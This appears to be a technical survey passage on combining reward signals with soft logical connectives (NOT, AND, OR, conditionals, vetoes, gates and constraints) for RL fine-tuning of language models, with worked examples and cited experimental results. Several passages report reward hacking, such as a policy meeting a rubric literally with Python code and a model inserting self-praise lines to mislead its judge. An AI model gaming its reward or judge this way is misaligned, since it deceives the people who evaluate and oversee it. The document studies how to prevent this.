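Negation also steers the policy towards low scores, where a reward model may have been trained on few comparisons. If annotators compared only ordinary answers, the model's scores for fragments and strange formatting are extrapolations. The soft NOT limits the effect of errors in these scores. Suppose the true value of r − ref is −4 and the reward model gives −6. The error raises the response's odds by less than 2% under the soft NOT with γ = 1, but multiplies them by 7.4 under subtraction. The soft NOT doesn't help when the reward model fails to detect the property. A response that repeats itself in different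 words may get a low repetition score, and the formula gives it nearly the full reward.

### Evidence from unlearning

There is little evidence on negated rewards in language models. The closest test of a soft NOT comes from unlearning, where the goal is to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain texts.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of those texts and never stops, much like subtracting a raw score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replace it with the loss

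−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))),

where π_ref is the model before unlearning and β is a constant. This is a soft NOT whose score is β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2p, where p is the sigmoid of that score. At the start the two models agree, so p is 0.5 and the methods take the same step. With β = 1, the step has shrunk to about 2% of the gradient-ascent step by the time a text has become 100 times less likely.

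Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model trained on the biographies of 200 fictitious authors must forget some of them. Under gradient ascent alone, the model's performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. Earlier methods worked poorly when the model had to forget 10% of the data, while versions of the new loss gave reasonable results at 50% or more. The best results also used a second loss that trained the model on the texts it was supposed to keep, so here too negation worked best when combined with a positive goal.

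These results support the bounded shape of the soft NOT, but the score comes from the policy's own probabilities on a fixed set of texts. Because the experiment doesn't use a learned reward model, it can't show whether a policy would learn to hide an unwanted property from one.

### Penalty criteria in rubrics

A rubric can express NOT with a negative weight, such as −2 for "invents a birth year", or with a positive weight, such as +2 for "does not invent a birth year". In a weighted sum with pass/fail verdicts, both versions rank responses the same way. Suppose two other criteria have weights of 5 and 3. A response that meets both but invents a birth year gets 6 points with the negative weight and 8 with the positive one. A response that meets only the first and invents nothing gets 5 or 7. In both versions, the response with the invented birth year scores one point higher because it meets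 the extra criterion, and GRPO gives the responses the same advantages.

The choice matters once the rubric uses a soft AND, because a negative number can't serve as a degree of truth. The avoidance condition enters the product or minimum as 1 − p. The wording may also affect the judge's answer. To check this, a developer can ask the judge both whether a response contains the mistake and whether it avoids it. If the two probabilities of "Yes" don't add up to about 1, at least one wording is unreliable.

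Mixing the two conventions reverses the penalty. If the judge gives a 1 for avoiding a mistake and the formula multiplies it by −2, responses that avoid the mistake lose points. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a format in which this could easily happen. It trains Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, with rubrics that include "pitfall" items. These have weights of −1 or −2, but the judge gives a 1 when the response avoids the pitfall. The reward formula prevents the reversal by adding up only the criteria with positive weights. A confirmed pitfall acts as a veto that cancels the credit for the answer and all the other criteria, so the size of the negative weight has no effect. If the judge returns no usable verdict on a pitfall, the response keeps its credit.

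When Tian and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, average accuracy on general and academic benchmarks was 66.25%. It rose to 67.74% when they added the rubric score, and to 68.04% when they also credited each criterion separately to the part of the response that met it. They did not report a run without the pitfall items, so we don't know how much negation contributed to these gains.

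## Writing the whole formula: conditions, vetoes and nesting

Most aims need more than one connective. For example, a developer training a model to answer factual questions might want each response to satisfy "(correct OR admits not knowing) AND NOT toxic". To turn this formula into a number, the developer starts inside the brackets and works outwards.

Suppose the model admits that it isn't sure, then offers a guess in a slightly rude tone. The degrees of truth are 0.3 for "correct", 0.8 for "admits not knowing" and 0.1 for "toxic". A response can admit doubt and still guess correctly, so both parts of the OR may be true, and the probabilistic sum is a reasonable choice. With the product for AND, the steps are:

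- correct OR admits not knowing: 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.8) = 0.86;
- NOT toxic: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9;
- the whole formula: 0.86 × 0.9 = 0.77.

A confident answer with degrees of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02 gets 0.335 × 0.98 = 0.33. With γ = 1, fine-tuning therefore multiplies the odds of the hedged answer relative to the confident one by about 2.4.

Moving the brackets changes which answers the formula rewards. The formula "correct OR (admits not knowing AND NOT toxic)" accepts a toxic answer as long as it is correct. An answer with degrees of 0.95 for correct, 0.02 for admits not knowing and 0.9 for toxic gets 0.10 under the original formula and 0.95 under this one.

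For training, the developer takes the logarithm, which turns the outer AND into a sum:

u = log(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) + log(1 − p₃).

The slopes for OR and NOT then apply to each part separately. For the confident answer, they are 0.60 on the correctness score, 0.10 on the admission score and −0.02 on the toxicity score, so the reward depends mainly on getting the answer right. For the hedged answer, they are 0.05, 0.13 and −0.10, so a better guess adds very little to the reward. Halving the degree of truth for "admits not knowing" restores some of the incentive to guess better. The hedged answer then gets 0.52, while an answer that scores 0.95 on correctness and 0.02 on both admission and toxicity still gets 0.93.

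### Conditionals

In classical logic, "if the request is dangerous, then refuse" means the same as "the request is NOT dangerous OR the model refuses". It is false only when the request is dangerous and the model doesn't refuse. Let d be the probability that the request is dangerous and f the probability that the response is a refusal. With the probabilistic sum, the conditional has the value

1 − d(1 − f).

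The table applies it to a dangerous request (d = 0.95) and a harmless one (d = 0.01). A refusal has f = 0.9 and a helpfulness of 0.1, and a full answer has f = 0.05 and a helpfulness of 0.9.

| Request | Response | If dangerous, refuse | Helpful AND (if dangerous, refuse) | (If dangerous, refuse) AND (if NOT dangerous, help) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | Refusal | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
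| Dangerous | Full answer | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Harmless | Full answer | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On the harmless request, the conditional is almost completely true whatever the model does, so a policy that refused everything would score very well. Adding "helpful AND" fixes this, but then the two responses to the dangerous request score almost the same, because a refusal isn't helpful. The developer needs a separate conditional for each kind of request, as in the last column.

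That formula has a weakness when the danger estimate is uncertain. Suppose d = 0.5 and the model writes a useless response that neither refuses nor helps. It fails whichever kind of request this is, yet the formula gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The error arises because the danger estimate appears twice, and the product treats the two appearances as independent. Calculating by cases avoids this. If h is the probability that the response is helpful, the value is

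d · f + (1 − d) · h,

which is 0 for the useless response.

A conditional is also easier to exploit when its condition depends on the response rather than the prompt, because the policy controls only the response. For example, the policy can satisfy "if the response gives medical advice, then it includes a warning" by never giving medical advice. A developer who wants the advice has to reward it elsewhere in the formula.

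### Equivalent formulas with different values

The laws of classical logic let people rewrite a formula without changing its meaning. Only some of these laws hold for soft connectives. The table gives the values of both sides of each law when every statement has a degree of truth of 0.5.

| Law | Minimum and maximum | Product and probabilistic sum | Łukasiewicz and capped sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
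| NOT (A AND B) = NOT A OR NOT B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 |
| A AND A = A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.4375 | 0.5 and 0 |
| A OR NOT A = true | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

De Morgan's law, in the top row, holds in every column because each column pairs an AND with its matching OR. The law fails if a developer uses the product for AND and the maximum for OR. For example, with A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, "NOT (A AND B)" is 0.55 but "NOT A OR NOT B" is 0.5.

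Under the product, "A AND A" gives p², so a duplicated criterion gains weight. The same thing happens less visibly in the third row. If A, B and C are independent, the true probability of "A AND (B OR C)" is 0.375. The expanded version gives 0.4375 because it treats "A AND B" and "A AND C" as independent, although both depend on A. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, expanding the formula lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.

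Only the minimum and maximum satisfy the laws in the second and third rows, but they don't make "A OR NOT A" fully true. Flinkow and colleagues designed a logic with a different compromise, in which the AND for independent statements adds losses and distributes over the smooth OR. If each loss is −log p and the smoothing parameter is 1, the AND multiplies probabilities and the OR adds them without a cap. Both sides of the third row are then 0.5. This value is correct if B and C can't both be true, but when statements overlap, the total can exceed 1.

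These results suggest that each statement should appear only once in a formula. If the statements are independent, the product and the probabilistic sum then give the exact probability of the whole formula. "A AND (B OR C)" is therefore better than "(A AND B) OR (A AND C)", where A appears twice. If a statement has to appear twice, as danger does in the paired conditionals, the developer should calculate by cases. The minimum and maximum are safer when many people, or another model, write the formulas and repetition is hard to prevent.

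### A language of soft and hard statements

Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turned such formulas into a small language for training agents. Each objective oₙ has a score rₙ between 0 and 1, and a formula can use it in four ways:

| Statement | Value |
| --- | --- |
| oₙ | rₙ |
| NOT oₙ | 1 − rₙ |
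| oₙ ≥ c | 1 if rₙ is at least c, otherwise 0 |
| oₙ ≤ c | 1 if rₙ is at most c, otherwise 0 |

The top two are soft and the bottom two are hard. AND is the minimum and OR is the maximum. NOT applies only to single objectives, but this is a minor restriction because we can use De Morgan's law to move a NOT from outside a bracket to the statements inside it.

Their example is a cleaning robot with the instruction "dust at least half of the house AND sweep as much as possible", written o₁ ≥ 0.5 AND o₂. If the robot has dusted at least half of the house, the formula's value is the share of the house it has swept. Otherwise, the value is zero. Weights can't express this, because they would let extra sweeping make up for missing dusting.

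Nottingham and colleagues trained a single agent to follow any formula in the language. One neural network encodes the text of the formula, and another uses this encoding to estimate the value of each possible move. The agent moved around a grid and had three objectives: staying on a road, avoiding hazards and moving right. The researchers trained it on 50,000 random formulas and tested it on 100 it had not seen. It did nearly as well as agents trained separately on each test formula. The gap widened in further tests with larger grids and up to six objectives.

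OR caused some trouble when a formula specified either the two rightmost columns or the two leftmost. The agent's policy contained loops in the middle of the grid, and the agent escaped them only because the environment sometimes replaced its move with a random one.

They also compared their agent with one trained on weighted sums, and found similar performance on formulas that use only AND. For this test they treated "o₂ AND o₃" as a weighted sum with weights of 0, 1 and 1. But they define AND as the minimum, which can differ between scores that have the same sum. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a minimum of 0.1, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a minimum of 0.5. The comparison therefore can't show whether a logical AND leads to better behaviour than a sum.

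Hard statements are useful for real requirements, but they discard detail. When Fan and colleagues reduced Mistral-7B's scores on PointRubric to pass or fail before averaging them, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 31.41%.

### Vetoes on an average score

Few developers of rubric rewards write out a logical formula, but many of their rewards contain one. The usual starting point is the average in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), where a judge model gives each criterion a 0 or a 1 and the reward is

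(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The paper also tries giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. The judge then chooses the connectives, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes the score harder to trace to individual criteria. The average of the criterion scores is easier to inspect, but it lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out.

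A veto blocks this for chosen conditions. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use the reward

(share of criteria met) × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ,

where each v is 1 if the response meets a veto condition and 0 if it breaks it. In words, this is "good on average AND condition 1 AND condition 2", and so on. A response that meets nine of ten criteria but breaks a veto gets 0 instead of 0.9. Ordinary criteria can still make up for one another inside the average.

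Li and colleagues add vetoes during training, in response to reward hacking. At each step they take the highest-scoring response to a prompt and compare it with a reference response that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the rubric. A judge model looks for criteria that the policy has met literally but not as intended. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The judge added a veto on anything other than a broadcast script. It can also rewrite a faulty criterion instead.

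To isolate the veto's effect, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with the same repair procedure but averaged the new conditions with the other criteria. They also tried the procedure without the reference responses. The results below are for instruction-following benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

| Training reward | InfoBench | FollowBench, share of prompts with every constraint met |
| --- | --- | --- |
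| Fixed rubric, averaged | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| New conditions, averaged | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| New conditions as vetoes | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| New conditions as vetoes, found without a reference | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto helped by one or two points. Without the reference responses, though, the vetoes left the model worse on both benchmarks than the fixed rubric did, probably because many of the vetoes were wrong. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about hacking when it had a reference and 67.1% when it didn't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a veto amplifies any mistake in the condition. If a condition wrongly fails a good response, the response loses a tenth of its reward when the condition is one of ten averaged criteria, but all of it when the condition is a veto.

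A veto can also apply to only part of the reward. For example, Tian and colleagues' pitfall veto doesn't affect their separate reward for correct formatting.

### Gates for essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. Their reward for a response is

content gate × format gate × weighted sum of all criteria.

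The format gate is 0 if the response mixes languages or gets stuck repeating itself. The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if more than one scores below 1. Additional criteria affect the reward only when the gate is open.

Yu and colleagues first stretch the criterion scores within each group of responses, so the degree of truth assigned to a response depends on the others in its group. They do this because some scores barely differ. In a task that asks the model to copy out text, for example, responses with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9. The stretched scores run from 0.5 to 1 if every response in the group reaches a set threshold, and from 0 to 0.5 if every response falls below it.

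Stretching the scores can close the gate on a strong response or keep it open for one that failed an essential criterion. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three responses score 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 on an essential criterion. Their stretched scores are 0.5, 0.78 and 1. If the same happens on a second essential criterion, a response that scores 0.95 on both criteria is treated as falling short twice and gets no reward. If the three responses instead score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the best one gets a stretched score of 0.5, so the gate stays open if it does well on the other essential criteria, even though it failed this one. Basing the gate on the original scores would avoid both problems, and the stretched scores could still go into the weighted sum.

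Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which answers questions about images, on three datasets. Average accuracy over 15 benchmarks was 77.7–78.2% with their method and 76.4–77.4% when the reward checked only the final answer. The two setups differ in their criteria, scoring and formula, so the comparison can't show how much the gate contributed.

Their figures show how reliable a judge has to be for gating. After special training, their judge scored 95.0% of criteria correctly but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, even though rubrics in this test averaged about three criteria.

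### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Some criteria apply only if another is met. A response shouldn't earn credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical warning if it gives no medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GEAR that builds these dependencies into the reward.

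Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric, with arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. Each arrow has a retention factor λ, the share of a criterion's score that survives if the condition is false. The default is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition, which decides whether the criterion applies at all. If criterion i has the judged probability pᵢ and depends on criterion j, its adjusted probability is

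qᵢ = pᵢ · (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ).

The bracket is the probabilistic sum of qⱼ and λ, so the equation can be read as "criterion i AND (condition j OR λ)", where λ acts as a statement with a constant degree of truth. If a criterion has several conditions, GEAR multiplies their brackets. The final reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total of the positive weights.

Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to "uses evidence well" and 0.2 to "the facts are right". If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the credit for evidence drops to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32. If it is a weak prerequisite, the credit drops only to 0.61.

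A penalty with an activation condition is another form of the earlier conditional. Let a be the probability that a response gives medical advice and m the probability that it omits the warning. A penalty of w points contributes −w·a·m to the weighted sum. The conditional "if it gives advice, then it includes a warning" has the value 1 − a·m, so a reward of w times this value differs from the penalty only by the constant w. A bonus for including a warning only when the response gives medical advice works differently, because the policy can earn it by adding advice that nobody asked for.

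Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, three times for each reward, and tested them on medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning. They compared GEAR with a plain weighted sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all credit when a condition fails. They also tested a version that writes the conditions into the wording of each criterion and then uses a weighted sum.

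| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Llama-3.1-8B, average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum, conditions in the wording | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

More than half of GEAR's average gain over the weighted sum comes from stating the conditions in the criteria, which requires no new formula. The dependencies also have to be correct. On the medical benchmark, GEAR scored 62.9, but only 55.8 when its graph was rewired at random, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7.

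Hard gating did worse than no gating, whereas the vetoes of Li and colleagues helped. The number of conditions may explain the difference. Each medical rubric has about 11 criteria and 11 arrows, so a judge has many chances to remove deserved credit by mistake. Lv and colleagues also blame noisy judgements. In 300 cases labelled by people, hard gating preserved only 23% of the credit on criteria whose conditions held, compared with 65% for GEAR. In a larger automatic test, the figures were 19% and 27%, so GEAR may still remove a lot of valid credit.

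When a criterion has several conditions, the product requires all of them. When Lv and colleagues instead used only the best-supported condition, which works like an OR, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 72.6 to 68.8. GEAR can't represent cases where either of two conditions is enough. Human auditors judged 91.7% of 180 dependency arrows valid, but they didn't check how many dependencies the graphs had missed.

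### Thresholds on averages

A developer can also impose a requirement as a constraint on training instead of putting it in the reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as maximising expected helpfulness minus the KL penalty while keeping the expected harmfulness score below a threshold.

The standard way to solve this problem turns the constraint back into a weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the combined reward as

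u = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ + λ₁c₁ + … + λₘcₘ,

where the r are the rewards to maximise, the c are the constrained rewards, and each λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The training algorithm adjusts the multipliers as it goes. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a multiplier rises while the policy violates its constraint and falls while the policy meets it. For fixed multipliers, the optimal policy is again proportional to π0 · exp(u/γ).

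The developer therefore chooses a required level, and training finds the weight. In one experiment, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximised a learned safety score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences, while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.647. Training raised the policy's helpfulness score from −0.887 to −0.648 and its safety score from −1.900 to −1.603. This left helpfulness 0.001 short of the requirement, but the policy met it on held-out data. The policy only had to choose between two existing responses to each prompt, which is much easier than writing new ones.

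The final reward is still a weighted sum, so no choice of multipliers can rank response X, which is good on both properties, above both Y and its mirror image. The constraint also applies to an average over responses. If the threshold on a harmlessness score is 0, a policy that scores 1 on 95% of its responses and −19 on the other 5% meets the constraint exactly. An AND reward scores each response separately, so the harmless responses can't make up for the harmful ones. Some later methods constrain the policy more strictly, for example by constraining the whole distribution of harm scores.

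*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that the multiplier method's guarantees hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't feasible. It instead proposes a fixed-weight penalty that applies only while expected harm is above the threshold. This removes the changing multipliers, but the threshold still applies to average harm.

Constraints can also set an upper limit on a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observe that human ratings get worse as the reward rises beyond some score. They found that this point depends on how strongly the combined reward models are correlated, and they use constraints to keep each model's score within its useful range. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with one reward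 model and describes the procedure, which is to train policies without a KL penalty, find the score at which a more trusted model's ratings peak, and then train a new policy to reach that score while staying close to the base model. The multiplier can range from −1 to 1, so training can lower a score that goes too high. The log-sigmoid transformation never pushes a high score back down, and its reference value may not be where the reward model stops being reliable.

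A constraint suits requirements about rates, such as "at most 1% of responses may be toxic". The developer can score each toxic response 1 and every other response 0, then limit the average score to 0.01. Suppose 10% of the base model's responses are toxic and the other rewards are the same for toxic and non-toxic responses. To reach 1%, the multiplier has to divide the odds of a toxic response by 11. With γ = 1, an AND reward in log form would have the same effect if a failed toxicity check counted as 0.09 instead of 0. In this case, the constraint sets the floor that the developer would otherwise have to choose by hand.

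## Training and selecting with the composite reward

A developer can use the finished formula for reinforcement learning, for picking the best of several responses without training, or for labelling pairs of responses for methods that learn from preferences. How far apart two responses score matters for reinforcement learning but not for selection, which depends only on which one scores higher.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

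Before training, the developer fixes the reference value for each property and keeps a frozen copy of the base model. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The system stores each response with the log-probability that the policy gave it.
2. Every reward model or judge scores every response, and the sigmoid of r − ref turns each score into a degree of truth.
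3. The formula combines these into one value p, and u = log p.
4. The frozen base model computes its own log-probability for each response. The system subtracts γ · (log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)) from u, which is the KL penalty for that response.
5. The algorithm subtracts a baseline to get the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. PPO takes the baseline from its critic, while GRPO uses the group's average and usually applies the KL penalty separately.

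The update uses only u, but the separate degrees of truth are worth storing because, if u stops rising, they show which property is limiting it. Judging against a long rubric can take a lot of compute. With eight responses per prompt and seven criteria, a judge that checks one criterion at a time runs 56 times per prompt.

Wang and colleagues needed a smaller γ with log-sigmoid-transformed rewards than with raw ones to reach the same KL, because the policy stops moving away from the base model once the transformed reward flattens. Comparing the two rewards at the same γ would therefore be misleading.

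Some developers drop the KL penalty. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) did so in *Soft-SVeRL* when they trained a Cohere model on checklist rewards with GRPO. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so it is no longer the base model conditioned on the formula. Only the limited length of training keeps the trained policy near the base model.

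### Best-of-k selection

Best-of-k draws k responses from the base model, computes u for each and returns the one with the highest u. It needs the reward models and reference values at inference time, but not γ, a critic or stored log-probabilities. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which response is chosen, since p and log p rank responses in the same order.

The log-sigmoid transformation never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt when there is only one property, but it can change which response wins when there are several. For example, X and Y tie on the sum of raw scores, but X wins on the product. Wang and colleagues used best-of-k partly because it tests the combined reward without the complications of training.

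A larger k has a similar effect to a smaller γ. The KL divergence from the base model is at most log k − (k − 1)/k, which is about 4.3 for k = 191, the largest value tried. Some of the reinforcement learning runs reached a KL divergence of about 14.

If 5% of the base model's responses satisfy the formula, the best of eight will satisfy it only 34% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 59 responses. A developer who wants to sample exactly from the base model conditioned on the formula can instead draw responses one at a time, keeping each with probability p, and stop when one is kept. This takes 20 draws on average if the mean of p is 0.05.

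### Ranking pairs for preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with no reward model used during training. When pairs are labelled for several properties, the labels can conflict, because a response may be better than the other on one property and worse on another. Wang and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each property, combining the rewards and ranking sampled responses by the combined reward.

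The developer samples several responses to each prompt, computes u for each and turns the ranking into pairs. The training set then holds the prompt, the two responses and the base model's log-probability for each. DPO minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x))]),

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one and β plays the part of γ.

A ranking discards the size of the difference between two responses. If X is always the preferred response, the loss keeps falling as the policy favours X more strongly, and the data don't show that the intended factor was only 1.8. The developer can keep this information by choosing the winner at random, with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂) for the first response. X would then win against Y 65% of the time. With enough such pairs, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on log p with γ = β. Wang and colleagues leave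 open whether training on the transformed reward itself works better than training on ranked pairs.

### The probability or its logarithm

In reinforcement learning, using p instead of log p as the reward changes the optimal policy. With γ = 1, training on the log of the product multiplies the odds of X relative to Y by 1.82, as before. Training on the product itself multiplies them by exp(0.81 − 0.4455) = exp(0.3645), or about 1.44. Only training on the logarithm gives the base model conditioned on the formula, because exp(log p) = p.

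Training on p and training on log p differ most on failures. Since p lies between 0 and 1, training on it with γ = 1 can favour one response over another by a factor of at most 2.7, even if the first is perfect and the second is certain to fail. If 5% of the base model's responses pass a pass/fail formula, training on p raises this share to only 12.5%, while training on log p with a floor of 0.01 raises it to 84%.

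For a pass/fail formula, a weaker KL penalty can make training on p equivalent to training on log p. Training on p with γ = 0.1 raises the share to 99.9%, the same as training on log p with γ = 1 and a floor of e⁻¹⁰. No choice of γ makes the two equivalent for graded values. A rise from 0.01 to 0.11 has the same effect as a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 when training on p, but when training on log p with γ = 1, the first rise multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by 1.1.

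The drawback of the logarithm is that one terrible response can dominate a GRPO group. Suppose a group of eight contains four responses with p = 0.9, three with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.0001. The table gives their advantages.

| Reward | Advantage at p = 0.9 | Advantage at p = 0.5 | Advantage at p = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log p | 0.46 | 0.26 | −2.63 |
| log p with a floor of 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.14 | −2.60 |
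| p | 0.86 | −0.45 | −2.10 |

With log p, the mediocre responses are reinforced more than half as strongly as the good ones, because both are so much better than the terrible one. The floor widens the gap between good and mediocre from 0.20 to 0.41, so a floor can be useful under GRPO even if no degree of truth is exactly zero. With p itself as the reward, the policy learns to avoid the mediocre responses.

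### When almost nothing passes

A strict AND is the all-pass reward from earlier, which is 1 only if a response meets every criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls it the all-or-nothing metric. If 5% of responses pass everything, 66% of GRPO groups of eight contain no pass (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the policy learns nothing from those groups. At a 1% pass rate, the share rises to 92%. Larger groups help, but at a 5% pass rate, 19% of groups of 32 still contain no pass.

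*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports this problem from training with a 0–1 outcome reward, where most groups carried no useful signal. A single criterion can also cause it in a strict AND, because a criterion that every response fails sets the whole group's rewards to zero. If the criteria are averaged instead, a criterion with the same verdict for every response adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes it. In *RuACT* (2026), a method that generates new rubric criteria during training, all eight responses got the same verdict on 64% of the candidate criteria. The method filters out candidates that don't separate the responses.

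The usual remedy is partial credit, which rewards the share of criteria met. Dash and colleagues use the term "relaxation gap" for the difference between this share and the strict AND reward. The gap is zero for a complete response and 0.9 for one that meets nine criteria out of ten, so it is largest for nearly complete responses. These responses benefit most from letting the criteria they meet make up for those they miss.

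Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B on the average of a judge's verdicts on the criteria in a checklist. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and most had five to eight criteria. Accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training on rewards from the rule-based checker gave 88.9%.

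They also trained with one overall yes/no verdict on each response. This reached only 80.8% with the smaller judge but 85.6% with the larger one, slightly above the checklist. Their explanation is that averaging many verdicts reduces noise, which matters less when the judge is good.

The smaller judge's error rates support the point about noise, but they aren't evidence for averaging in particular. The judge accepted 87% of the criteria that responses met and 28% of those they didn't. When asked for one verdict on the whole response, it accepted 48% of responses that met every criterion and 34% of those that didn't, perhaps partly because it judges meaning as well as the rules. The table compares a complete response with one that misses one criterion, assuming six criteria and independent errors.

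| Reward | Average for the complete response | Average for the incomplete response | Typical random error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overall verdict | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Average of six verdicts | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Product of six verdicts | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The product and the average separate these two responses about equally well relative to the noise, and both do much better than the overall verdict because the criteria are judged separately. Averaging is still better at telling poor responses apart, such as one that meets two criteria and one that meets four.

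He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared the connectives directly. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a strict AND, with partial credit and with an equal mixture of the two. The mixture gives 1 to a complete response and half the share of criteria met to any other. It is a special case of a reward that Dash and colleagues use,

R = 1 if s = 1, and R = βs otherwise,

where s is the share of criteria met. Setting β = 0 gives the strict AND, β = 0.5 the mixture and β = 1 plain partial credit.

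| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict AND | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Partial credit | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Each score is the percentage of responses that meet every criterion. The strict AND did best overall, although partial credit scored eight points higher on instructions from earlier turns. The average given for the mixture looks like an error, because its three scores average 52.8, which would put it last.

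Two features of this experiment favour the strict AND. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, so it measures what the strict reward trains for. The model also met every criterion on 51.4% of the benchmark prompts before training. If the training prompts were about as hard, almost every group would have contained both passes and failures. A developer whose model passes 1% of the time can't expect the same result.

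The strict AND also made it easier to block reward hacking. The model had begun adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" that could mislead the judge. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one against responses that break off early. Under the strict AND, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward.

With GRPO, the effect of the mixed reward changes as the policy starts to produce complete responses, meaning ones that meet every criterion. In a group with no complete response, β multiplies every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The advantages are then the same as under plain partial credit for any positive β. Once a group contains a complete response, a small β puts that response well ahead of the rest. The mixed reward therefore provides a signal on hard prompts and strongly favors complete responses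 on easier ones, without the developer having to change β during training.

None of these rewards can make up for poor criteria. When Dash and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1's checklists with ones written by the untrained policy, IFEval accuracy after 200 steps was 75.1% instead of 82.4% with the smaller judge, and 81.0% instead of 84.0% with the larger one.

### What group normalisation does to a logical reward

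When GRPO normalises a reward, subtracting the group's mean doesn't affect the comparison between responses, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt affects the policy update.

If a group has two responses, with p = 0.99 and p = 0.999, the log-sigmoid transformation gives them almost equal rewards. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the better response gets the same advantage as if the values had been 0.01 and 0.99. GRPO therefore undoes much of the flattening on prompts where every response is good.

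Leaving out the division would preserve the flattening. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 do this, but it worked badly when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Without the division, none of the model's test outputs had the right format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Their reward was a plain sum, with correctness scored from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so a log-probability reward might behave differently.

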